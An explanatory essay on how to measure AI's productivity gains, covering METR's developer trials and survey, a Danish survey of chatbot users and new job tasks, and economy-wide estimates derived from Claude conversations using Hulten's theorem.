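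METR judged that the missing developers and tasks mattered most, so the late-2025 figures are probably a lower bound on the speedup. It thought the bias was limited because only a minority of developers and tasks seemed to be missing.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate the size of the bias from METR's data. TFD found a speedup of 6% over the whole sample, 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD got a speedup of 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the high end of the sample. TFD deliberately chose these assumptions to give a high figure.

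Even so, 20% may be too low, because a task that AI shortens from 20 hours to two is far outside the range TFD used. Suppose a developer submits ten tasks that each take two hours by hand and 6% less time with AI, but withholds one task that AI shortens from 20 hours to two. The submitted tasks give an uplift of 20 ÷ 18.8 = 1.06x. Including the withheld task would raise the uplift to 40 ÷ 20.8 = 1.92x.

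### Which tasks end up in a trial

Whether the 20-hour task should count depends on which uplift the analyst wants. If the developer would have done it by hand before AI, it is an old task and 1.92x is the old-task uplift. Otherwise it is a Cadillac task and 1.92x is the new-task uplift. If having it done was worth three hours of ordinary work, the value uplift is (20 + 3) ÷ 20.8 = 1.11x, much closer to the trial's estimate.

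In a report on its 2026 survey, METR suggests that developers in both trials chose tasks based on a time somewhere between what the tasks take without AI and what they take with it. This is likely because each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. If a task takes ten hours by hand and one hour with AI, a developer without AI would do it only if it were worth at least ten hours of other work. With AI, it needs to be worth only one. A developer who submits the task to the trial has an even chance of either, so it should be worth at least about 5.5 hours. The trials therefore include some, but not all, of the tasks that developers do only because they have AI.

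Uplift on this in-between basket is not a bound on value uplift in either direction. To see how it might behave, suppose the engineer who writes documents and pull requests entered all their work in such a trial and planned around the average of the two time costs. Under the square-root value formula, the results would be:

| Speedup on pull requests | Old-task uplift | Trial result | Value uplift | New-task uplift |
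|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.40x | 1.41x | 1.50x |
| 5x | 1.67x | 2.00x | 2.24x | 3.00x |
| 100x | 1.98x | 2.92x | 10.0x | 50.5x |

The trial's estimate is close to value uplift when speedups are small. When speedups are very large, the estimate is much too low, because the risk of having to work without AI keeps the engineer from submitting many pull requests.

METR thinks that in early 2025 developers weren't yet changing their tasks in response to AI, so time savings and value gains were probably about the same. By late 2025, some developers were changing their tasks.

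The trials also left out meetings and other work that isn't programming, and developers in the early-2025 trial were asked to split up any task longer than two hours. If programming used to fill half the day, an uplift of 1.22x on programming alone gives an old-task uplift of 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 1.22 + 0.5) = 1.10x for the whole day.

A smaller complication is that Becker and colleagues at METR compared the logarithms of task times, which gives a short task as much influence as a long one. The uplift formulas weight tasks by hours instead. If AI doesn't affect a one-hour task but cuts a nine-hour task to three hours, the total falls from ten hours to four, an uplift of 2.5x, while averaging the logarithms gives 1.73x. Other estimation methods produced a similar slowdown in the early-2025 trial, so the choice mattered little there. It would matter more if agents save the most time on long tasks.

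### Fixing the task or randomising people

In METR's trials, developers chose the tasks, and METR randomised whether they could use AI on each one. Researchers can instead give everyone the same task, or randomise AI access by person and let people choose their own work.

| Design | Tasks covered | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task for everyone | One chosen by the researchers | Speedup on that task | It may be unlike ordinary work |
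| Random assignment of tasks | Those that developers submit | Uplift on a basket between old and new | Developers withhold tasks |
| Random assignment of people | Old tasks in one group, new tasks in the other | Value uplift, if value is measurable | Keen AI users refuse to join |

In 2023, Peng and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers to write the same simple web server, as *Echoes of AI* (2025) recounts. Those with GitHub Copilot, an early AI assistant that suggests code, finished about 56% faster. Automatic tests checked that the servers worked, so both groups produced roughly the same thing. Becker and colleagues object that the task was very basic and probably resembled much of the code the AI was trained on. Even a trial with a realistic task would measure only the speedup on that task, the m of the earlier formulas, and not how much of the day such work takes up.

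METR has since gone back to fixed tasks, but with AI in both groups. In the pilot study reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

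This design avoids asking anyone to work without AI, but it measures only the gain from one model to the next. To get the uplift over no AI, METR would have to multiply 1.8x by the uplift from Opus 4.6 on the same task, which someone would still have to measure. Statisticians use a similar multiplication to link price indexes year by year.

Researchers can also avoid the refusals by estimating how long tasks would take without AI. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a LessWrong post, proposes paying engineers to complete about 50 tasks with the latest coding agent, at an estimated cost of around $10,000 for each new AI model. Researchers would compare the engineers' times with estimates for an unaided person, such as 80 hours for a basic program that runs JavaScript code. But few engineers would have spent 80 hours on such a program without AI, so a large part of the measured speedup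 could come from Cadillac tasks.

Randomising people rather than tasks deals best with changes in what people do, because each group can choose its own tasks. However, METR expects even fewer people to volunteer if they might have to give up AI for all of their work. The design also needs many more participants because developers differ greatly in speed. METR's trials cancel out much of this variation by comparing the tasks each person does with AI to the tasks the same person does without it.

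### Counting pull requests

When people choose their own tasks, researchers usually add up their output by counting finished pieces of work. Cui and colleagues did this in three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Access to an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). Weekly pull requests rose by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the gains went mostly to junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. METR's 16 developers were also senior and knew their code well, so the two results conflict less than the headline figures suggest.

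The number of pull requests can rise by more than the value of developers' work. In the earlier example where pull requests become twice as fast, counting them would give an uplift of 2x, above the upper bound of 1.5x, because the count leaves out the documents. Becker and colleagues also object that developers may split the same work into more pull requests when they use AI.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared counts at different stages of production, using records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. After a firm adopted coding agents, its developers submitted 23% more pull requests. The numbers of finished work items and projects rose only slightly, and neither rise was statistically significant. The data rule out an increase in output of more than 12%.

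Bigger work items do not seem to explain why pull requests rose without a detectable rise in finished work. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each item would take an engineer and found no change in the average. Code review seems to have become a bottleneck. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments and a larger share of the code needed revision. Firms chose when to adopt agents, so this was not a randomised trial. The result assumes that, without agents, early adopters would have developed in the same way as late adopters and firms that never adopted. It is also an average that includes employees who never used the tools. Still, the estimated gain at the same firms was 23% in pull requests and too small to detect in finished work.

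Weighting pull requests by size does not clearly solve the problem. The research group Epoch AI did this for 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository, using three AI models to estimate how long each accepted pull request would have taken by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours by hand on 8% of their working days, compared with 2% a year earlier. The 2% was only two days out of 101, and the share fell below 1% before it rose. On the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

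Like new-task uplift, this method counts every pull request as worth the time it would have taken before AI, so Epoch AI treats the method's figures only as an upper bound on the time saved.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Surveys are cheaper than trials and don't require participants to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported a speed gain of 3x. METR also asked about the gain in value in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

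The Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* quotes from the value questions. In substance, they were:

- How many people with your skills and knowledge, but without AI, would your team need to hire to replace you?
- How many months would it have taken you without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- What fraction of the value you deliver now would you deliver without AI?

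METR intended the fraction to be roughly 1 divided by the number of months, so that someone who answered "two months" would also answer "half", but the answers differed noticeably. METR also expected the number of people to exceed the number of months, because several people have to coordinate their work, but found no clear sign that it did.

Some of these differences could arise because the questions were slightly different, so different answers could both be correct. Suppose AI doubles a researcher's speed at everything, but a second month's worth of work is worth only half as much as the first. Matching last month's work without AI would take two months, which is an uplift of 2x. In one month without AI, the researcher would deliver 1 ÷ 1.5, or 67%, of the current value, which is an uplift of 1.5x. Careless answers probably also contributed. About two-thirds of respondents triggered at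 least one of METR's checks for anomalies, most often by giving impossible time allocations. METR removed just ten people for giving many anomalous answers.

METR had expected Cadillac tasks to make the gap between speed and value even larger. For example, an academic who spends 10% of the week using AI to build websites that would take 30 times as long by hand would have a speed gain of at least 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x, even if the websites are worth little. The speed question is also ambiguous, because respondents could have been thinking of either their old tasks or their new ones.

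METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. They may have answered more accurately because they knew about the early-2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected because of it. They may also do work on which AI helps less, or have less freedom to switch to work on which it helps more. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation but can't distinguish between them using the survey.

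Seven respondents gave answers of 10x or more to at least two of the value questions, and METR examined each case in detail. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described AI abilities that METR found doubtful. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than value. METR had too little information to judge the other two. These seven gave the most extreme answers, so their cases provide little evidence about whether the median is too high.

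The survey is hard to compare with the trials. Respondents recalled a value gain of 1.3x for March 2025. Developers in the early-2025 trial had expected about the same gain from AI, but their measured uplift was 0.84x. Unlike those developers, though, most respondents don't maintain huge software projects that they have known for years. METR also points out that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, when AI was more capable. The only study METR knows of that measured both perceived and actual speed for the same people on the same scale is its own trial of 16 developers.

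Selection may also widen the gap between trial and survey results. Enthusiastic AI users avoid trials in which they might have to work without AI, but they don't have that reason to avoid surveys. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI.

Self-reported time savings can also fall while the technology improves. In a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, even though coding agents improved a great deal over that time, as reported in InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). One possible reason is that developers had started to compare themselves with the previous year, when they already had AI, rather than with working without it.

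## New job tasks in Danish workplaces

METR's survey asked how much time and value people gain from AI. Some of the time saved may go to work that exists only because of AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked Danish workers about both the time savings and the new work. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces completed the survey in late 2024. They worked in 11 occupations where chatbots can speed up at least one typical task: teaching, software development, journalism, marketing, accounting, law, human resources, financial advice, customer support, IT support and clerical work.

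Statistics Denmark sent the survey invitations and linked the answers to monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024, so the researchers didn't have to rely on workers' own accounts of their pay. About 22% of the people invited completed the survey. To check whether keen participants gave different answers, Humlum and Vestergaard randomly varied the size of a lottery prize for taking part. Larger prizes brought in more people, and the answers barely changed. But even the largest prize raised the response rate by only about three percentage points, so this test is weak evidence about people who would never respond.

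### Time saved, earnings and hours

About 60% of respondents had used a chatbot for work. These users saved an average of 3.0% of their working hours, or 72 minutes in a 40-hour week. Marketing professionals saved 6.1%, software developers 5.6% and teachers 0.7%. The figures are rough because respondents chose among three ranges of minutes saved per day of use. Humlum and Vestergaard counted "more than an hour" as 90 minutes and then adjusted for how often each person used chatbots.

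To estimate the effect on pay, they compared chatbot users with similar people in the same occupation who didn't use chatbots and whose employers didn't encourage it. Users earned 4% more, or 9% more if their employer encouraged chatbot use, but these gaps already existed before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. After the release, users' earnings and hours changed no more than those of non-users. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Daily users, people who saved more than an hour per day of use, and people with new AI-related tasks did no better. About 98% of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

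Total hours didn't change detectably at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The only clear difference was that by December 2024, chatbot users had shifted more of their working time into new occupations than non-users had, by about 4% of a full-time job.

Output may have risen even though pay stayed flat, because employers may have kept the gains. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains reached their earnings. At that rate, a 3% time saving would raise pay by at most 0.2%, which is far too small to detect. The researchers couldn't measure output directly because the company accounts available to them ended in 2022.

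Another possibility is that workers overestimate the time they save, as METR's developers did. Humlum and Vestergaard put more weight on a third explanation, that workplaces absorb the saved time by reorganising work. Of the users who reported saving time, 85% said it would go to other tasks, 29% to more of the same task, 7% to breaks and 6% to leisure (they could choose more than one). The question asked what people expected to do with the saved time, which may not be what they did.

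### What the new tasks are and who does them

Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 8% of users said chatbots had given them new kinds of tasks. The share was about 18% where employers encouraged their use, supplied a chatbot and provided training. Training alone was associated with a larger increase than encouragement alone. In the earlier version of the study, 8.4% of all workers, including those who didn't use chatbots, reported new kinds of tasks from chatbots.

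These shares may be too low, because the question was whether chatbots had increased the respondent's workload. Someone who swapped an old task for a new one of the same length could reasonably have answered no.

Respondents described their new tasks in their own words, and two people sorted the answers into categories. Depending on the occupation, between 53% and 91% of the new tasks directly involved AI. The rest included meetings with customers and other work that was new to the person but not to the profession. The AI-related tasks fell into three groups:

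- **Producing content (42%).** Marketing professionals wrote prompts for product descriptions and social media posts, and journalists used chatbots to suggest interview questions.
- **Checking and compliance (35%).** Accountants reviewed AI-generated figures, office clerks made sure that nobody gave confidential information to a chatbot, and teachers looked for homework that pupils had written with AI.
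- **Fitting AI into the workplace (26%).** Software developers adapted coding assistants to their projects, and legal professionals wrote rules for using AI.

The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, perhaps because some tasks belong to two groups. For example, Humlum and Vestergaard count drafting rules for AI use as both compliance and integration.

Some of this work falls on people who don't use AI. About 4% of non-users said chatbots had increased their workload, as did 10% of teachers who had never used one. Most of these teachers' extra work was monitoring and responding to their pupils' use of AI.

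### Why saved hours can overstate the gain

Suppose a teacher works 40 hours a week and used to spend ten of them preparing lessons. With a chatbot, drafting the lessons takes seven hours. The teacher then spends an hour correcting the drafts and another hour looking for AI-written homework. The teacher spends the last hour on exercises tailored to individual pupils, which there was no time for before.

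| Activity | Hours before AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching, marking and meetings | 30 | 30 |
| Drafting lessons | 10 | 7 |
| Correcting the chatbot's drafts | 0 | 1 |
| Looking for AI-written homework | 0 | 1 |
| Tailored exercises | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

If the teacher reports three hours saved, the old-task uplift seems to be 40 ÷ 37 = 1.08x. But a lesson isn't ready until someone has corrected it, so preparing the lessons takes eight hours and the uplift is 40 ÷ 38 = 1.05x. The hour spent on suspicious homework also counts, because marks need it to keep their old meaning, and including it lowers the uplift to 40 ÷ 39 = 1.03x. The gain is therefore one hour, a third of the reported saving, which the teacher uses to produce the tailored exercises.

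A trial that randomly gave chatbots to some teachers would not detect the full loss, because pupils would use AI whether or not their teacher did, and both groups of teachers would spend an hour looking for it. The old work plus this hour would take 41 hours without a chatbot and 39 with one, so the trial would find an uplift of 41 ÷ 39 = 1.05x. This figure is right for a teacher deciding whether to use a chatbot, but too high for a government that wants to know how chatbots have affected schools. Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison of users with non-users has the same limitation, since it cannot detect an effect that is the same for both groups.

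The survey did not measure how long the new tasks take, so nobody can calculate the correction for Denmark. Respondents may also have already subtracted the time they spend checking AI output, in which case subtracting it again would understate the gain.

A rough calculation suggests that correcting for new tasks would lower the average saving only modestly. If 18% of users spent an hour a week on new tasks that produced nothing of value, and none of them had allowed for it in their answers, the average saving would fall from 72 minutes a week to 61. The correction matters more for teachers, whose average saving of 0.7% is only 17 minutes a week. A teacher who saves that much but spends half an hour a week checking suspicious homework has lost time overall.

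### Valuable, checking and defensive tasks

This teacher's three new activities affect productivity differently. Pupils value the tailored exercises. Correcting drafts is extra work that comes with using AI, much like cleaning a machine. Looking for AI-written homework is defensive work that offsets harm from other people's use of AI. It can be well worth doing once pupils have chatbots, but at best it restores what the school had before.

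| New task | Time accounts | Wages | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable, such as tailored exercises | Record the hours, but not what the result is worth | Rise if the employer values the result and shares the gain | Rises if someone buys the result, but may miss it in a public service |
| Checking, such as correcting drafts | Overstate the gain if workers report savings before checking | Pay for the hour like any other | Counts only the finished product, so checking adds nothing by itself |
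| Defensive, such as detecting AI-written homework | Record the hours as ordinary work | Pay for the hour like any other | Counts it as output if a household or government buys it, but as a cost if a firm does |

An hourly wage can't distinguish the three, because an employer may pay the same for each. A firm will pay someone to block AI-written scams if the scams would otherwise cost it more than the salary. The wage then reflects the loss the firm avoids, even though the firm would be better off if nobody sent the scams.

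Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces for final use, accounts fairly well for the work of checking AI output. If a publisher employs an editor to correct AI-written text and sells the same number of books, GDP is unchanged and output per hour falls. The same happens if the publisher buys the editing from another company, because statisticians subtract purchased inputs.

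Defensive work is harder to measure because statisticians count it differently depending on who pays for it. If a bank buys software to block AI-written scams, the software counts as a cost of providing banking. If a household buys the same protection for $100, GDP includes $100 of consumption, just as it would for food, even though the household may be no safer than it was before the scams began. Statisticians may estimate a public school's output partly from staff costs, in which case an hour spent detecting AI-written homework counts as much as an hour of teaching.

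The Danish categories don't match this division. Humlum and Vestergaard class detecting AI-written homework as compliance, along with keeping confidential data out of chatbots, which is extra work that comes with using AI. They class redesigning exams around pupils' use of AI as integration, though it is largely defensive. Setting up a coding assistant is also integration, but it is closer to an investment, because it takes time now and may save time later. Even the content group includes old work done in a new way, such as drafting routine emails. The 42% is therefore not the share of new tasks that are valuable, nor is the 35% the share that are wasteful.

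### Acemoglu's harmful new tasks

Some new tasks cause the harm that defensive work has to offset. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) gives examples such as deepfakes, misleading digital advertisements, addictive social media and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Companies can earn money from some of these, and GDP includes what people spend on them, so measured output can rise while people become worse off.

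To quantify this, Acemoglu uses research by Bursztyn and colleagues on Instagram and TikTok. They found that people would pay to use these apps as long as others were using them, but would prefer that nobody used them. Both can be true if staying off the apps while one's friends use them is worse than joining them. Acemoglu takes the estimates to imply that such apps can add about $53 a month per user to revenue while reducing welfare by the equivalent of $19.

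Acemoglu then applies this ratio to a larger group of activities, consisting of social media and the contest between attackers and defenders in IT security. In the resulting example, AI appears to raise GDP by 2%. The loss of welfare is:

2% × 19 ÷ 53 = 0.72%

GDP would rise, but people would be worse off by the equivalent of a 0.72% fall in consumption. A government that relied on GDP would get both the direction and the size of the change in their welfare wrong.

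The result depends on several strong assumptions, including that harmful AI tasks do as much damage per dollar of revenue as Instagram and TikTok, and that the same ratio holds for IT security, where the harm works quite differently. The $53 also seems to be what users would pay for access, but these apps are free and earn money from advertising. If actual revenue were $30 a month and the harm were still $19, a 2% rise in GDP would come with a welfare loss of 1.3%. Acemoglu calls the calculation very speculative and keeps it separate from the paper's main forecast of productivity growth, which covers only existing tasks.

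The calculation also includes no beneficial new tasks. The Marginal Revolution blog post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) objects that Acemoglu has no evidence that most new AI products are harmful. It says that people who make pictures with the image generator Midjourney mostly seem to enjoy it, rather than feeling forced to join in because their friends do. A LessWrong post, *contra acemoglu on ai*, makes a similar objection and adds that Acemoglu gives no reason to expect AI's harms to resemble those of social media.

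The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Language Log's *Macroeconomics of AI?*, argues that much of AI's benefit will come from new goods. Before a product exists, its price is effectively infinite, so its arrival can bring a much larger gain than doing an old task slightly faster. The size of the gain depends on how well existing products already met the same need.

These are fair objections to the 0.72% figure, which is better read as an illustration than as an estimate. They don't undermine the more general point that GDP can count harmful products as gains. One widely used harmful product would be enough to make GDP overstate AI's benefits, even if most new products were good.

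### New work since 1940

History gives some reason to expect new tasks to become a large and lasting part of work. In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller traced new job titles from 1940 to 2018 and found that new kinds of work have employed a large share of workers. Humlum and Vestergaard see their Danish results as consistent with this pattern, in which technology takes over some tasks while creating demand for people to do others.

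Acemoglu also thinks larger productivity gains will probably depend on new tasks for workers, especially low- and middle-paid workers, but he doubts that AI research is currently aimed at creating those tasks. The disagreement is therefore more about how much of the new work created by AI will be valuable than about whether new work can be valuable.

The history of job titles can't settle that. It shows that employers were willing to pay for new work, which is good evidence that the work was useful to them. But a cybersecurity analyst may have a new title and a good salary in a job that exists mainly because of attackers. Most of the Danish tasks are also still small parts of existing jobs, and some, such as setting up chatbots, may largely disappear once the tools are in place.

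Still, if new work grows as it did after 1940, a fixed set of old tasks will cover a shrinking share of what people do. An analyst who measured exactly how much faster a 1940 office could type its letters today would learn very little about a modern office's productivity. Leaving out new tasks would then be a serious error, and so would counting every hour spent on them as a gain.

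## Economy-wide gains estimated from chatbot transcripts

The Danish survey covered 11 occupations, and METR's trials covered one. To estimate AI's effect on a whole economy, researchers need a speedup for every kind of work and a rule for adding the speedups together. Anthropic has estimated speedups from conversations with its Claude chatbot and combined them using Hulten's theorem, which other economists had already used to forecast AI's effect on productivity.

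### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten published the theorem in 1978. A small productivity gain in one activity raises the productivity of the whole economy by the gain times the activity's weight. If bookkeeping has a weight of 2% and becomes 5% more productive, total factor productivity rises by:

2% × 5% = 0.1%

The weight is the value of the activity's output divided by GDP. For work that people do, it equals the task's share of all wages times labour's share of national income, as Tamkin and McCrory (2025) explain in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*. If a task accounts for 5% of wages and labour receives 60% of income, the task's weight is 3%.

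The theorem applies to small changes in a competitive economy without distortions. It contains no elasticity of substitution, because a small time saving is worth about the same however people use the saved time. If a bookkeeper already divides the day sensibly, another minute of bookkeeping is worth as much as another minute of anything else.

This no longer holds when the saving is large, because the gain then depends on how much more of the task is worth doing. According to Cunningham, the theorem is safe to use only if the speedup is small or applies to nearly all of the work.

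For larger speedups, economists usually multiply the weight by the natural logarithm of the speedup. Cunningham and Whitfill point out that this assumes an elasticity of 1, meaning that if a task takes half as long, people do twice as much of it.

### From conversations to a national total

Tamkin and McCrory sampled 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, and turned them into an estimate for the US economy in five steps:

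1. They matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US government database that lists what people in each occupation do.
2. They had Claude estimate how long a competent professional would need for the same work without AI, and how long the user had spent on it with AI. For each O*NET task, they took the median of these estimates.
3. They calculated the gain on each task as the logarithm of the ratio between the two times. Tasks that didn't appear in the sample got a gain of zero.
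4. They had Claude estimate how workers in each occupation divide their time. Programmers, for example, spend an estimated 23% of theirs writing and maintaining code.
5. They multiplied each gain by the task's share of the occupation's time and by the occupation's share of all US wages, and then added up the results.

Suppose workers in one occupation earn 1% of US wages and spend 23% of their time writing code, which AI lets them do five times as fast. That speedup adds 0.01 × 0.23 × ln 5 = 0.0037, or 0.37%, to US labour productivity.

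Claude estimated that the average task would have taken 1.4 hours and cost $55 in wages without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80%. Tamkin and McCrory assumed that AI would take ten years to reach every workplace and arrived at an extra 1.8% of labour productivity growth a year, about equal to the US average since 2019. Software developers contributed 19% of the gain, more than any other occupation. Multiplying the 1.8% by a labour share of 0.6 gives 1.1% a year for total factor productivity. The labour productivity figure assumes that firms also invest more in response to AI.

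METR condenses the whole calculation into one line:

11% of tasks × ln 5 ≈ 17%

The product, 0.177, is a change in logarithms, so it corresponds to a 19% rise in output per hour, or 1.8% a year for ten years. Cunningham had earlier reconstructed a similar total, 20%, by multiplying 25% of tasks by an 80% time saving. METR's version is closer to the published method, which adds up logarithms.

Tamkin and McCrory assume that AI stays at its late-2025 level for ten years and that everyone comes to use it for every task in their sample. They don't offer the result as a forecast.

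### How reliable the time estimates are

Saving 80% of the time on 11% of all work would free 8.8% of the country's paid hours. Danish chatbot users, all in occupations well suited to the technology, reported saving 3.0% of their hours in late 2024. Both figures could be right, since the Danes had older models and did not yet use them for everything, but the gap is a reason to examine the 80% estimate closely.

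Tamkin and McCrory ran two checks on Claude's estimates. In the first, they reworded the question, and the new answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 with the original ones, which shows that Claude is consistent but not that it is accurate. In the second, Claude read the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their working time. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

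Neither check covers how long tasks take with AI. A transcript ends when the user closes the chat, so it doesn't show the time spent reviewing and correcting the result afterward. Suppose a task takes 90 minutes by hand and 18 minutes in the chat, a 5x speedup. If the user spends another 27 minutes fixing the output, the true speedup is 2x. Using 2x instead of 5x for every task would cut the gain from 1.8% a year to 0.11 × ln 2 ÷ 10, or about 0.8%.

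People also tend to use Claude for the work it does best. At the extreme, teachers spent 11 minutes developing curriculum materials that Claude estimated would take 4.5 hours by hand. That estimate may be accurate for those materials, but the time saved may be far from typical of lesson planning.

McCrory has since used much smaller speedups. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek, Jones, McCrory and colleagues, starts from a log gain of 0.30 to 0.45 each time someone uses AI for a task, or a speedup of 1.35x to 1.57x. This range is based on field trials and data from leading firms, and the paper describes it as about a quarter of the log gain of 1.6 (about 5x) estimated from Claude conversations. Applied to METR's 11% of tasks, it would give an economy-wide gain of 0.3% to 0.5% a year.

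### Rare tasks, failed tasks and elasticities

Two months after the first estimate, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) revised it in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. They used one million Claude.ai conversations and one million records from Anthropic's API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Both samples date from November 2025, just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5.

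A larger sample picks up more rare tasks, so Appel and colleagues had to decide how often a task must appear before it counts. The estimated gain was 1.8 percentage points a year with a minimum of 200 conversations in a million, the same as in the earlier estimate, and about 5 points with a minimum of 15. They chose the higher minimum because it reproduced the earlier result, so the agreement between the two Claude.ai estimates is not independent evidence.

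The cut-off matters this much because a task that qualifies counts as sped up for everyone in the country who does it, while a task with 199 conversations counts as not sped up at all. At a fivefold speedup, 5 points a year would mean that AI speeds up about 31% of all work instead of 11%.

In the revision, Appel and colleagues also accounted for failures by having Claude judge whether each conversation had succeeded. On Claude.ai, the success rate was about 70% for the simplest requests and 66% for college-level requests. Multiplying each task's gain by its success rate lowered the estimated total from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API.

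This adjustment may be too small. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 12 minutes with Claude, which succeeds two times out of three. Multiplying the log of the fivefold speedup (ln 5) by two thirds gives an adjusted speedup of 2.9x. But if the user notices a failure only at the end and then does the task by hand, the average time is 12 + 60 ÷ 3 = 32 minutes, a speedup of 1.9x. With METR's 11% share, the gain would be 0.7 percentage points a year instead of 1.2. Appel and colleagues' method fits better if workers can tell in advance which parts of a task Claude will get right.

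They also tried different elasticities of substitution between the tasks within an occupation. The effect is easiest to see by putting METR's two inputs, an 11% share and a fivefold speedup, into the CES formula from the software engineer's example:

| Elasticity | Calculation | Total gain | Points per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 ÷ (0.89 + 0.11 ÷ 5) | 10% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 ÷ (0.89 + 0.11 ÷ √5)² | 13% | 1.3 |
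| 1 | 5^0.11 | 19% | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | (0.89 + 0.11 × √5)² | 29% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.89 + 0.11 × 5 | 44% | 3.6 |

The published figures are somewhat lower. At an elasticity of 0.5, Appel and colleagues report 0.7 to 0.9 points a year, or 0.6 to 0.8 after adjusting for failures. At an elasticity of 1.5, they report 2.2 to 2.6 points before that adjustment.

Most of the difference at 0.5 seems to come from their formula. They raise each speedup to the power (σ − 1) ÷ σ, where σ is the elasticity, while the table uses σ − 1. Their formula gives the gain when workers divide their time as they did before AI, but that report describes workers specialising in the tasks that AI speeds up most. At σ = 0.5 the formula gives 0.9 points, the same as the table's top row, so "0.5" in that report is equivalent to an elasticity of 0 for people who can rearrange their day. At 1.5 it gives 2.3 points with METR's inputs.

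There is little evidence on which row is right. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which was originally estimated for three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. It is probably easier to substitute one kind of document for another than an electrician for a manager, so a figure for broad groups may be too low for tasks within one job.

### Shifts within a task group

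METR thinks the total is more likely to be too high than to be a lower bound like old-task uplift, even though the O*NET weights describe the work people did before AI. This is because each O*NET task is a group of different tasks, like the engineer's mix of features and small scripts. One entry for secretaries covers invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements and other documents. AI may write a memo from source material five times as fast but save no time on an invoice that already takes a minute to fill in from a template.

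Suppose a secretary used to spend ten hours a week on documents, and AI makes one hour of that work five times as fast. The old documents now take 9 + 0.2 = 9.2 hours. The gain for the group is 10 ÷ 9.2 = 1.09x, or 9%, whereas a fivefold speedup on all ten hours would be a gain of 400%. The next table extends this to the whole economy, assuming that AI speeds up the same fraction of old hours in every group that makes up METR's 11%:

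| Share of the group's old hours that become five times as fast | Gain for the group | Gain for the economy over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 25% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 67% | 5.8% |
| 100% | 400% | 19% |

Those are gains on old tasks, and the secretary may also benefit from writing more memos. Suppose half of the ten hours now goes to memos that AI speeds up. Without AI, the current documents would take 5 + 5 × 5 = 30 hours, so new-task uplift for the group is 3x. The value uplift is between 1.09x and 3x. Even if it were 3x in every group, the economy would gain 13%, well short of 19%.

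An analyst could not detect the problem from transcripts and time records. The conversations would all show a fivefold speedup and the secretary would still spend ten hours a week on documents, just as if AI had made every document five times as fast to produce and the elasticity were 1. METR concludes that if people shift far enough within groups, the speedup in the transcripts can be arbitrarily large while the gain in value is arbitrarily small. The range of elasticities in Appel and colleagues doesn't help, because they too apply one speedup to each O*NET task.

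An alternative is to count each performance of a task separately, so that reviewing one contract with AI doesn't speed up the reviews people do without it. Korinek and colleagues do this in their scenarios for 2030. In the middle one, AI can affect 30% of tasks, people use it for 40% of the occasions on which they do those tasks, and each use brings a gain of 0.45 in logarithms. With a labour share of 0.6, total factor productivity rises by:

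0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%

Their full model, with an elasticity of 0.5, gives 2.9%, so Hulten's theorem is a fairly good approximation when speedups are this modest.

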